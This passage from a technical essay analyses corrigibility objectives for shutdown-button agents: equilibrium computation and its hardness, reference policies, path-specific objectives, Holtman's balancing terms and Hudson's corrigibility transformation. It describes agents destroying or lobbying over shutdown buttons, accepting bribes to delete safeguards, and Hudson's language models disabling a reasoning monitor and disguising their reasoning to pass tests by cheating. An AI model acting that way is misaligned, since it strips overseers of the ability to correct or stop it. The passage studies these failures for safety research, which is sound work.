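For such a sample, let $v$ be the pseudo-utility of $d$. No action earns more than $v$ against $d$, so none earns more than $v + \varepsilon/2$ against $x$. Because $d$ is an exact solution, it uses only best responses, so each action sampled from it earns exactly $v$ against $d$ and at least $v - \varepsilon/2$ against $x$. The mixture $x$ therefore earns at least $v - \varepsilon/2$ against itself, and its regret is at most $\varepsilon$.

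$x$ is one of finitely many mixtures of $k$ actions, so a computer can calculate the regret of each in turn and stop at the first mixture whose regret is small enough. Nobody can sample from $d$ instead, because it is unknown.

The same $x$ can serve in both roles because the polling step covers all $n$ actions at once, including those in the sample. The argument also shows that every action $x$ uses is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response. This is slightly stronger than required, because an approximate solution may in general include a few bad actions at low probability.

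### What quasi-polynomial means

The running time is $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of $n$. As the number of actions rises from a thousand to a million, $n^{\log_2 n}$ grows from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{120}$. The polynomial $n^3$ grows from $10^9$ to $10^{18}$ over the same range, while the exponential $2^n$ grows from a number with 302 digits to one with more than 300,000.

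The $\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent does a lot of damage. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula asks for a sample of 1,521 actions, which is more than the agent has. The number of possible mixtures is

$$\binom{2520}{1521} \approx 10^{733}.$$

With 1,000 actions, the naive exact method, which tries every set of actions, takes about $10^{301}$ attempts. The approximate method is much slower at this size. At a precision of 0.1, it becomes faster than the exact method only somewhere between 6,000 and 7,000 actions, where neither is feasible. Even if a regret of 50 percent were permitted, the approximate method would have to try $10^{100}$ mixtures with 1,000 actions.

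These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and a much smaller sample may be enough. In the four-action game with the shutdown button, a sample of two (shut down, make 10 paperclips) gives the exact solution. Still, a quasi-polynomial running time is not necessarily practical.

The quasi-polynomial algorithm matters mainly because it suggested that a polynomial-time one might exist. Tim Roughgarden writes in his lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), that theorists reflexively conjecture a polynomial-time algorithm whenever they see a quasi-polynomial one. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured an algorithm with a running time of $O(n^{k+\varepsilon^{-c}})$ for some constants $k$ and $c$, which would be polynomial for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

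### What polynomial time can guarantee

Progress towards that conjecture has been slow. For general two-player games, the best regret bound known for a polynomial-time algorithm fell from 75 percent of the payoff range to 50 percent in 2006, 38.2 percent in 2007 and 33.9 percent in 2008. Lowering it to one third took about fifteen more years.

Two results in October 2026 got below 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to 30.95 percent in any two-player game. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives one that gets arbitrarily close to $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or 29.3 percent, in symmetric games. This second algorithm returns one strategy for both players to use, which is what a single agent needs.

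The old bound of one third has a short proof in their setup. The proof uses an auxiliary game in which one player picks a pair of actions $(i, j)$, the other picks an action $k$, and the first player wins $N_{ik} - N_{kj}$ from the second. This game is zero-sum, so it is easy to solve. Let $v$ be the amount the first player can guarantee.

If $v$ is at most one third, the second player's optimal strategy $x$ is good enough. If $m$ is the least that $x$ earns against any action, then no action earns more than $m + v$ against $x$. Since $x$ earns at least $m$ against itself, its regret is at most $v$.

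If $v$ is more than one third, consider the first player's optimal strategy, and let $a$ and $b$ be the distributions of $i$ and $j$ in it. For every action $k$, the payoff of $a$ against $k$ is at least $v$ higher than the payoff of $k$ against $b$. Averaging this over $k$ drawn from $a$, and then over $k$ drawn from $b$, gives

$$a^{\top}Na \;\ge\; a^{\top}Nb + v \;\ge\; b^{\top}Nb + 2v \;\ge\; 2v.$$

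No payoff exceeds 1, so the regret of $a$ is at most $1 - 2v$, which is less than one third. Jaillet and Farina improve on this by repeatedly mixing a little of another strategy into $a$. They choose the weights so that the best response's advantage falls faster than the strategy's own payoff does. One round of mixing lowers the bound on regret to 32.3 percent, and thirteen rounds lower it to 30 percent.

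The mathematics is good, but 29 percent is of little use to a designer, because an agent that always destroys its shutdown button in the four-action game has a regret of only 10 percent.

### Rubinstein's lower bound

The conjectured polynomial-time algorithm for every constant precision probably doesn't exist. As Rubinstein showed in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), there is some constant $\varepsilon > 0$ for which finding an approximate equilibrium takes time

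$$n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n},$$

where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Apart from that correction, this matches the sampling algorithm.

The result needs a stronger assumption than the hardness of PPAD. It can't rely on PPAD-completeness at constant precision, because if the problem were PPAD-complete, the sampling algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. So Rubinstein assumes an exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, End-of-the-Line, the problem of finding another end of a line through an enormous set of points, takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$, where $m$ is the combined length of the two programs that describe the line. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $m$ by a factor of some power of $\log m$.

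The proof turns an End-of-the-Line problem of size $m$ into a game with about $2^{\sqrt m}$ actions for each player. Write $M$ for that number. An algorithm that takes $M^{\log M}$ steps on the game then takes

$$2^{\sqrt m \cdot \sqrt m} = 2^m$$

steps on the original problem. Anything substantially faster on games would also beat $2^m$ on End-of-the-Line, contrary to the hypothesis.

The hard part is making the game robust to errors of a fixed size. In earlier constructions the line ran between neighbouring points of a grid, so a fairly small error could make one point indistinguishable from the next. Rubinstein replaced the points with words from an error-correcting code, which puts consecutive points far apart. But each part of a code word depends on a large share of the original point, and a payoff can depend on only one action from each player, which can encode only about $\sqrt m$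 bits. To get around this, Rubinstein used ideas from the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, which a reader can check by reading only a small part of them.

The lower bound also applies to channel-ignoring maximization. If we first shift the payoffs of the original game to lie between 1 and 2, the construction of Gale, Kuhn and Tucker multiplies a small regret by at most about nine. Because this factor is constant, a fast method for solving the agent's problem to within a small enough constant error would give a fast method for Rubinstein's games.

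Rubinstein's constant could be tiny, while the best polynomial-time algorithm gets no closer than 29.3 percent. Nobody knows whether getting within 1 percent or 10 percent is hard. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove under the same hypothesis that every constant below 100 percent is hard once a game has enough players. But the agent's problem has only two players, so this result doesn't settle the question.

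### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI models refuted the best-known hypothesis of this type, which raises the question of whether Rubinstein's is still credible.

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true/false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With $n$ variables, exhaustive search tries up to $2^n$ assignments. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that needs about $1.62^n$ steps, which is still exponential. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that such improvements have a limit: for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$.

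OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved that there is no such limit. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI announced its own proof ten days later. Both companies produced versions in Lean, which a computer can check. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof by the end of November.

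Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is $n$ divided by $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, up to a constant factor. This divisor grows without limit, which is enough for a refutation, but it grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.95 for a thousand variables, 1.1 for a billion, and 2 for $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The constant factor can easily outweigh a divisor this small.

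The algorithm does something new only on much larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the paper's parameters and the tests that the algorithm applies to its input, and found that it tries every assignment when the input is below a certain size. For the version with the best bound, that size is $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, it is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is therefore exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical solvers, which adds a new condition after each dead end.

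### Whether Rubinstein's assumption survives

Rubinstein's hypothesis is about End-of-the-Line, so refuting the one about 3-SAT doesn't automatically refute it. But we can write "this point is an end of a line, and not the given start" as a 3-SAT formula, using roughly one variable for each elementary operation in the two programs. The number of variables is then proportional to $m$, the size that Rubinstein's hypothesis refers to. Computational Complexity notes that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables, but End-of-the-Line doesn't have this problem.

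The new algorithm therefore also solves End-of-the-Line in time $2^{O(m \log\log m/\sqrt{\log m})}$. It decides whether a solution exists, so one can find a solution by fixing its bits one at a time. A strict version of the hypothesis for PPAD, in which solving the problem requires time $2^{cm}$ for some constant $c > 0$, is also false.

Rubinstein's version is not strict, because its tilde allows the exponent to be smaller by a power of the logarithm. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save no more than that, and they conclude that the refutations do not directly contradict this version.

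Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein remarked in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that a quasi-polynomial lower bound follows from a weaker assumption, namely that an intermediate problem takes time about $2^{m^{\alpha}}$ for some $\alpha$ above one half. In this problem, one has to approximately satisfy most of the gates in a kind of circuit. OpenAI has since proved that End-of-the-Line translates into approximate problems of this kind with only a slightly more than proportional increase in size. So even if someone found an algorithm for End-of-the-Line that took $2^{m^{0.6}}$ steps, a far bigger improvement than October's, approximate equilibria could still be impossible to compute in polynomial time.

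Rubinstein called a refutation of the hypothesis unlikely because there are matching lower bounds for algorithms that can only run the two programs on one point at a time. Roughgarden mentions the same kind of evidence in his lectures but calls the hypothesis's plausibility "far from clear". The October algorithms are a reason to side with Roughgarden. They work on the formula itself rather than only evaluating it at points, so those lower bounds don't apply to them.

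None of this affects the PPAD-completeness theorems, which make no assumption about running times. The belief that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm doesn't depend on either exponential-time hypothesis, and the new algorithm is far from polynomial. The case against exact solutions is therefore unchanged. The case against approximate solutions rests on a stronger assumption, which was not refuted in October, although a stricter version of it was.

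### Equilibria that computers have found

Practical results are much more encouraging than the guarantees. For example, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015) that they had computed a near-equilibrium for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has more than $3 \times 10^{14}$ situations in which a player must act. After 68 days on 4,800 processor cores, their strategy could lose at most about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand on average, even to a perfect opponent, or about 0.002 percent of the payoff range. A person could play against the strategy for a lifetime without being able to tell it from an exact solution.

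However, a program can play well and still have high regret. Poker is a far larger game when players can choose the size of their bets, and for years the best programs solved a simplified version of it. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), Viliam Lisý and Bowling tested several of these programs with a fairly simple method for finding weaknesses. The programs did well in competitions against each other but were remarkably poor approximations of an equilibrium.

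Two-player poker is also zero-sum, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. Such games are a special case that fast algorithms can solve, even exactly. The agent's problem usually isn't zero-sum. In the four-action game, for instance, two copies of the agent can both get 10 or both get 0. The success at poker shows that size alone need not be an obstacle, but it provides little evidence about games that aren't zero-sum.

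Experiments on games that aren't zero-sum are smaller. *Simple Search Methods for Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham, 2008) tried small sets of actions first, which beat the Lemke–Howson method on most of its test games. The two-player games had 300 actions per player and came from GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators. *An Empirical Study of Finding Approximate Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (John Fearnley, Tobenna Igwe and Savani, 2015) compared exact and approximate methods on games with up to 2,000 actions per player. It found that GAMUT was a poor test of approximate methods, because many of its games have a solution without randomization or some other approximate solution that is easy to find. The researchers had to add new families of games to get a meaningful comparison.

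As with random games, a shutdown button tends to remove those easy solutions. A solver's record on standard games is therefore weaker evidence than its measured regret on games in which the channel reacts against the agent's choice.

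## The view that the objective should not be a fixed point

Designers could also avoid the search for an equilibrium by changing the objective. In Taylor and Olah's definition, the agent's policy both produces the channel's distribution and has to be the best policy against that distribution. If something else fixes the distribution, the problem becomes ordinary optimization, and the hardness theorems no longer apply.

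The agent can still have no incentive to act on the channel. But the designers have to supply something the original rule doesn't need, such as a default policy or a way for the agent to refuse a shutdown without penalty. The agent may also plan without accounting for what will actually happen to the channel.

### A reference policy chosen in advance

Armstrong made the simplest proposal of this kind in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. The designers choose a reference policy $d_0$, such as a default action or a random choice among all actions. The agent works out how the channel would respond to $d_0$ and picks the action with the highest expected utility given that response. With the payoff matrix $N$ from before, it computes $N d_0$ and takes the action with the largest entry.

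This is no harder than checking the regret of a proposed equilibrium. The agent never needs to randomize, because some action always has the largest entry. The agent also gains nothing by tampering, as under Taylor and Olah's rule.

In the four-action game with the shutdown button, suppose the reference policy is to shut down immediately. The humans wouldn't press the button under that policy, so the agent plans for an unpressed button and makes 10 paperclips, and the humans then press it. If the reference policy is instead to make 10 paperclips, the humans would press the button, so the agent plans for a press and shuts down, and the humans don't press it. Each answer takes one line of arithmetic, but in both cases the agent is wrong about the button.

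### Three small games

Armstrong compared several rules on three games. One action earns the payoff and another sets the channel, as in the two-copy picture of Taylor and Olah's rule. The payoffs below are only examples.

- In the stag hunt, hunting a stag earns 3 if the channel responds to "stag" and 0 if it responds to "hare". Hunting a hare always earns 2.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3 if the channel responds to cooperation and 0 if it responds to defection. Defecting earns 5 and 1 respectively.
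- In the skew coordination game, the agent goes left or right and earns 1 only if the channel responds to the opposite direction.

| Rule | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Skew coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximization | stag | cooperate | left or right |
| Choose both actions freely | stag, with the channel set by stag | defect, with the channel set by cooperation | left, with the channel set by right, or the reverse |
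| Use one distribution for both and maximize the pseudo-utility | stag | cooperate | half left, half right |
| Taylor and Olah | stag, if the agent takes its best solution | defect | half left, half right |
| Fixed reference | stag if the reference hunts stag more than 2/3 of the time, hare if less | defect | whichever direction the reference takes less often |

(Armstrong gave the last entry the other way round, apparently by mistake, since matching the channel earns nothing.)

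In the prisoner's dilemma, Taylor and Olah's rule and the fixed reference both make the agent defect, because defecting earns more whatever the channel does. The agent's real utility is then 1, because the channel responds to what the agent actually did. An ordinary maximizer takes that response into account, cooperates and gets 3.

An objective without the fixed-point condition can still be unsafe or hard to compute. For example, one rule uses a single distribution $d$ for both roles and maximizes $d^{\top}Nd$. In the four-action game, this rule selects always destroying the button, with a pseudo-utility of 9, because the agent can now improve its score by choosing a convenient channel distribution. The maximum can also be harder to compute than an equilibrium. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus showed in 1965 that the maximum of such an expression can give the size of the largest group of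 mutually connected points in a network, and finding that size is NP-hard. A fixed reference avoids both problems because the agent cannot influence the channel's distribution.

### Two objections to a fixed reference

In the discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Taylor objected that the agent's beliefs about the channel no longer match reality. Suppose the reference policy is to act at random, and humans don't press the button on an agent that acts that way. The real agent is then confident that nobody will press the button, so it spends no resources on checking the button. It has no incentive to stop humans from pressing it, but it might not notice when they do.

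Armstrong replied with a version that works step by step. The agent accounts for everything it has done and seen so far, and uses the reference distribution only for the action it is considering. Once it has done something that could provoke a press, it will look at the button, even if it had not expected to. Taylor answered that predicting the channel requires a policy for the rest of the game, not just for the next action. Taylor also worried that an early version of the agent would want to rewrite itself to keep its current estimate of a press, instead of letting later evidence change it.

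Another suggestion was to choose a reference policy that predicts the agent reasonably well even after the agent responds to the prediction. This would correct the beliefs, but the reference policy would again be a fixed point.

The other objection came three years later and concerns a detail of Armstrong's formula. With $e$ for the background evidence, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_b P(B=b \mid e)\;\mathbb{E}\,[U \mid A=a,\, B=b,\, e].$$

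The first factor ignores the agent's action, as intended. The second factor treats the state of the button as an observation, and the agent can influence what that observation implies. Suppose honest work earns 10, and a lottery ticket pays 1,000 with a chance of one in a million. The agent buys a ticket and arranges for something to press the button if it loses. An unpressed button then implies that the agent won. If the reference policy makes an unpressed button 90 percent likely, the scheme scores $0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900$, although it earns only 0.001 on average. The commenter called this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

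This is another case of managing the news, and the same remedy works. With $do(B=b)$ in the second factor, the scheme scores only a thousandth. So this objection succeeds against the original formula but not against the idea of a fixed reference. Taylor's objection is harder to answer.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea of a reference into a general method. The designers draw a causal diagram, mark the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means (the "delicate state", which is the channel), and choose a default action $\bar a$. The agent then maximizes

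$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,],$$

which is the utility of taking action $a$ while the channel $Z$ does whatever it would have done under $\bar a$. Effects of the action that pass through the channel do not count, while effects along every other path do.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An ordinary maximizer barges and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates as though the person will stay on the path, so it expects no gain from barging and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making one action in ten random, so that the agent sometimes barged by accident. Its average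 reward rose to 1.43 because it took the short way after those accidents. With a penalty of 11 for each barge, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary maximizer averaged −1.

The method also fixes a flaw in Taylor and Olah's rule. In the coin-flip game, their rule leaves out the information the coin gives about the button. The path-specific calculation includes it because, under the default action, the button would still have been pressed on heads. The agent therefore makes a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which raises its real utility from 5 to 9.5.

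A second experiment simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so a system could get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as the channel and compared three ways of estimating how those preferences would have developed by default: simulating a default policy, applying a simple rule of natural drift, or freezing preferences at their starting values. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to the training time. But preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. Removing the incentive could only reduce the harm, because good recommendations change tastes as a side effect.

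Once the default is in place, the computation is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues state that the usual convergence guarantees apply only if the default does not depend on the agent's current policy. They list Taylor and Olah's rule as a special case of their framework, but that rule uses the agent's own policy as the default, which this condition excludes.

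This approach requires considerable work from the designers, who need a causal diagram, a sensible default and some way to observe the channel. They also need a simulator, or strong assumptions in place of one, because no experiment can measure a path-specific effect beyond a single time step. Measuring one would require observing the same world under both the action and the default, which is impossible. The agent also loses an accurate view of its own influence. If its behaviour differs from the default in a way that provokes the humans, its plans do not account for their reaction.

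### Balancing terms

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, changes the agent's rewards and leaves its forecast of the channel unchanged. In the example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car always earns 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, which they do after step six, and −2 from then on. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

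Without a correction, the simulated agent lobbied for a later button press whenever lobbying had any effect. When each effort delayed the press by two steps, the press never came. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 ended the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Designers would have to guess this number before starting the agent. If people chose it at the time of the press, the agent would have a reason to lobby over their choice.

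Holtman therefore has the agent calculate the correction itself when the button is pressed. In the state $x$ of the world at that moment, it receives a single extra reward of

$$f(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $V_N(x)$ is the total reward the agent could have expected from $x$ onwards under its original rewards, and $V_S(x)$ is the total it can expect under the new ones. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, so the 19 remaining steps are worth about 8.65 undiscounted steps. That makes $V_N$ about 173 and $V_S$ about 86.5, and the correction is the difference, about 86.5. From the press onwards the agent therefore gets 173 in total, as much as if nobody had pressed the button. At every lobbying strength for which its results are shown, the simulated agent with this correction built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones, and never lobbied.

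Holtman's correction depends on the actual state when the button is pressed, whereas the correction in Armstrong's utility indifference averages over possible worlds. Under Holtman's correction, an agent whose button is pressed after it loses a coin toss therefore gets only the value of a lost toss.

The two values come from ordinary planning problems, which a computer can solve by working back from the last step. To set them up, the designers must supply both reward functions, a reliable way to detect the press, and a model good enough for estimating the value of a future that will not happen. Holtman's proof also assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact, which can be false. In one simulation, the agent refused a visitor's offer of four free petrol cars for deleting the correction, but accepted when the visitor offered six.

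Although the agent can forecast the press perfectly, it barely uses the forecast. In one run it stopped production in step six to build a faster petrol line, and the press came before it could use the line. It also let an outside process destroy its ability to build electric cars, which it would need later. Holtman fixed that second fault by adding a penalty term of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent's prospects after a press fall below a set minimum. The agent then gave up one car in step three to stop the process. The penalty partly provides an incentive to keep shutdown working, which both utility indifference and Taylor and Olah's rule lack.

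### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts from the observation that an agent won't pay to prevent a shutdown request if it can refuse the request for nothing. So the designers first give it that ability. Every action $a$ now comes in two versions: $a_0$, which rejects any update to the agent's goal, and $a_1$, which accepts it. (A shutdown counts as an update.) Then they replace the original goal $G$ with a new reward,

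$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,[i=1].$$

The term $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total reward, under the original goal, that the agent could expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ while rejecting updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it rejects them, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. It also becomes myopic, maximizing only the immediate reward, so long-term consequences affect its choices only through the prediction $Q_G$.

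The agent crossing the grid, for example, might score 10 by going straight to the target and rejecting a shutdown request, 3 by going straight and accepting it, and 8 by taking a detour to switch off the requests. With a bonus of 1, going straight scores 11 if the agent accepts and 10 if it rejects, while the detour scores 9 and 8. The agent therefore goes straight and accepts the request if it comes. Hudson proved that this works for any goal that assigns no value to its own survival, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update.

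In a version of this grid with 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted shutdown 89 percent of the time in one setting and 92 percent in another. These rates are about as high as possible, since the request came only 90 percent of the time. Agents with the usual training accepted it in 6 and 8 percent of runs. Hudson also trained agents that could not refuse, and they learned to press the switch instead in 63 and 80 percent of runs.

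In a second experiment, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that made them stop picking unripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted the update in 95 to 98 percent of cases. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, with 96 percent of agents accepting, but only 74 percent accepted when fruit was scarce.

The effects in language models are large but harder to interpret. Hudson gave three models 64 programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it noticed. When the models had a command for disabling the monitor, they used it 73 percent of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they used it 1 percent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to 0.1 percent. But that prompt told the models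 to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so the drop in disabling mostly shows that they followed an instruction. The drop in disguising is better evidence, but the original prompt asked the models to avoid getting caught and the new one did not, and nearly all the disguising came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

This approach requires a prediction of long-term reward, which reinforcement learning systems often learn anyway. But Hudson defines the optimal policy within an equilibrium of policies, because an agent whose goal might change has to predict what it would do under its new goal. If refusal always works, the goal never changes in the calculation, so no equilibrium is needed. If the goal can also change in ways the agent cannot refuse, its best plan depends on what its successors would do, and their best plans may depend on what it would do.

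A drawback is that designers must build a working way for the agent to refuse the updates they want it to accept, and let refusals take effect often enough in training for the agent to learn the value of refusing. The transformed agent plans as though no update will ever happen, so it doesn't prepare for one. The method also covers fewer channels than Taylor and Olah had in mind. An agent can refuse a shutdown, but there is no obvious equivalent of refusal when the channel is a user's political opinions.

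### The case for keeping the fixed point

Taylor's objection to a fixed reference is also the main argument for the original rule, which makes the agent's estimate of the channel correct. In the solution of the four-action game, the agent plans for the humans to press the button half the time, and they do.

No reference policy can guarantee that the agent's beliefs are accurate without leading back to a fixed point. Suppose a reference produces the channel distribution $q$, the agent chooses a best response $d$ to $q$, and $d$ also produces $q$. Then $d$ is a best response to the channel distribution it produces, which is Taylor and Olah's condition. A fast general method for choosing accurate references would therefore also find equilibria quickly. If no method can do that, any fast way of choosing references must sometimes leave the agent with false beliefs.

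Those beliefs can be only slightly false. If the reference's probability of a press is within one percentage point of the true probability, the agent's regret under Taylor and Olah's rule is at most 2 percent of the payoff range. If humans rarely press the button whatever the agent does, designers could probably find such a reference by watching the agent for a while.

The fixed point also makes beliefs accurate only on average. The estimate of one half is wrong in each particular case, because the state of the button depends on which action the agent took. A path-specific agent does better in the coin game, and Holtman's agent can forecast the press exactly. So the claim that only a fixed point keeps beliefs accurate holds only for rules that replace the channel with one overall distribution.

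For a shutdown button, the alternatives look more practical, because designers can specify a default behavior and can build a mechanism for refusal or calculate a correction. The fixed point is easier to justify where no default makes sense. In the recommendation experiment, the default policy showed people random articles. No real service would do that, so an agent trained this way would plan for users with tastes they would never have developed. Taylor and Olah's rule doesn't need a default policy, because it takes the channel's distribution from what the agent actually does.

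## Whether a nearly optimal agent is still safe

Designers who keep Taylor and Olah's rule will often have to accept a policy with some regret. In the four-action game, the exact solution never destroys the shutdown button, but a policy with small regret might still destroy it often. Regret is an average over everything the agent does, so it can stay small even if the agent often takes a harmful action, as long as that action scores nearly as well as the best one.

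### Sabotage with little regret

We can work out the regret of any policy in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* by hand. Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips half the time and destroys the button the other half. The humans press the button only when the agent makes 10 paperclips, so $p = 1/2$. Making 10 paperclips then scores 5 and destroying the button scores 4.5, for an average of 4.75. The best response scores 5, so the regret is 0.25, or 2.5 percent of the payoff range.

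| Policy | $p$ | Pseudo-utility | Best response | Regret (share of range) | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% make 10, 50% shut down | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% make 10, 40% shut down, 10% destroy | 0.5 | 4.95 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| 50% make 10, 50% destroy | 0.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% make 10, 90% destroy | 0.1 | 8.19 | 9 | 8.1% | 8.1 |
| Always destroy | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

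The agent that shuts down 51 percent of the time and otherwise makes 10 paperclips never destroys the button, yet it has about twice the regret of the agent that destroys the button one time in ten. So designers can't predict how much sabotage to expect from the size of the regret alone. Real utility is a misleading guide, because it rises as the agent destroys the button more often.

### A bound on harmful actions

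To infer safety from low regret, we need to know how much payoff the agent loses each time it takes the harmful action. The action's dominance margin is the largest $g$ for which some mixture of other actions beats it by at least $g$, whatever the distribution of the channel. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong et al., 2022) uses the same idea for games with any number of players.

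Now take a policy with regret $r$, in the same units as $g$, that uses the harmful action with probability $w$. Replace the harmful action with the mixture that beats it, and leave the rest of the policy alone. The channel's distribution stays fixed in this comparison, so the pseudo-utility rises by at least $wg$. But no change can raise it by more than $r$, by the definition of regret. Therefore $wg \le r$, or

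$$w \le \frac{r}{g}.$$

For destroying the button, a good mixture is to shut down 5 percent of the time and make 10 paperclips 95 percent of the time. Its advantage is

$$0.05 \cdot 10p + 0.95 \cdot 10(1-p) - 9(1-p) = 0.5$$

for every $p$. No other mixture guarantees more, so the margin is half a paperclip, and the probability of destroying the button is at most twice the regret in paperclips. The agent that destroys the button half the time has a regret of 0.25, so it meets this bound exactly. So does the agent that destroys it one time in ten.

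The probability that the agent destroys the button is at most 20 times its regret, measured as a share of the payoff range. A regret of 1 percent therefore allows the agent to destroy the button up to 20 percent of the time. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a thousand, designers would need a regret of at most 0.005 percent.

If the agent loses $c$ paperclips by destroying the button, instead of one, the margin is $c/2$, because the lost paperclips matter only if the button is unpressed, which happens half the time at $p = 1/2$. The exact solution also has $p = 1/2$, so sabotage is least discouraged there. If the agent loses only a hundredth of a paperclip by disabling the button, it can do so every time with a regret of only 0.1 percent.

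The agent's other suspicious option, pressing its own button, is much less worrying. Its margin is 2.5 paperclips, so an agent with a regret of 1 percent presses the button at most 4 percent of the time.

The bound does not get worse as the number of harmful actions grows. If each of them has a margin of at least $g$, we can replace them all at once, and their combined probability is still at most $r/g$. It also holds for every policy with the given regret, so it doesn't matter which solution the agent is near if there are several. (Adding randomness to the agent's choices can make a solution easier to find, but it may also give the harmful actions a small probability that would otherwise be zero.)

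### Finding the margin

A computer can find the margin quickly. Let $U_{ib}$ be the utility of action $i$ when the channel has the value $b$, and let $a$ be the harmful action. The task is to choose the mixture $x$ and the number $g$ so as to

$$\text{maximize } g \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i U_{ib} - U_{ab} \ge g \;\text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

We only need to check each value of the channel separately, because the score against a distribution is an average of the scores against the individual values. The resulting problem is a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. With 1,000 actions and a button that is either pressed or unpressed, the program has 1,001 unknowns and only two constraints apart from those that make $x$ a probability distribution.

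Designers can therefore certify this kind of safety without finding the fixed point. They compute the margin, then train or search until the regret is low enough. Computing the margin doesn't require the table $P$, which describes how humans respond to the agent, so the margin remains valid if humans behave unexpectedly.

If designers do trust $P$, they can use the payoff matrix $N = UP$ instead of $U$. The test then covers only channel distributions that the agent's actions can produce, which may give a larger margin. For example, if the humans never pressed the button more than 10 percent of the time, the margin for destroying it would be 0.9 paperclips instead of 0.5.

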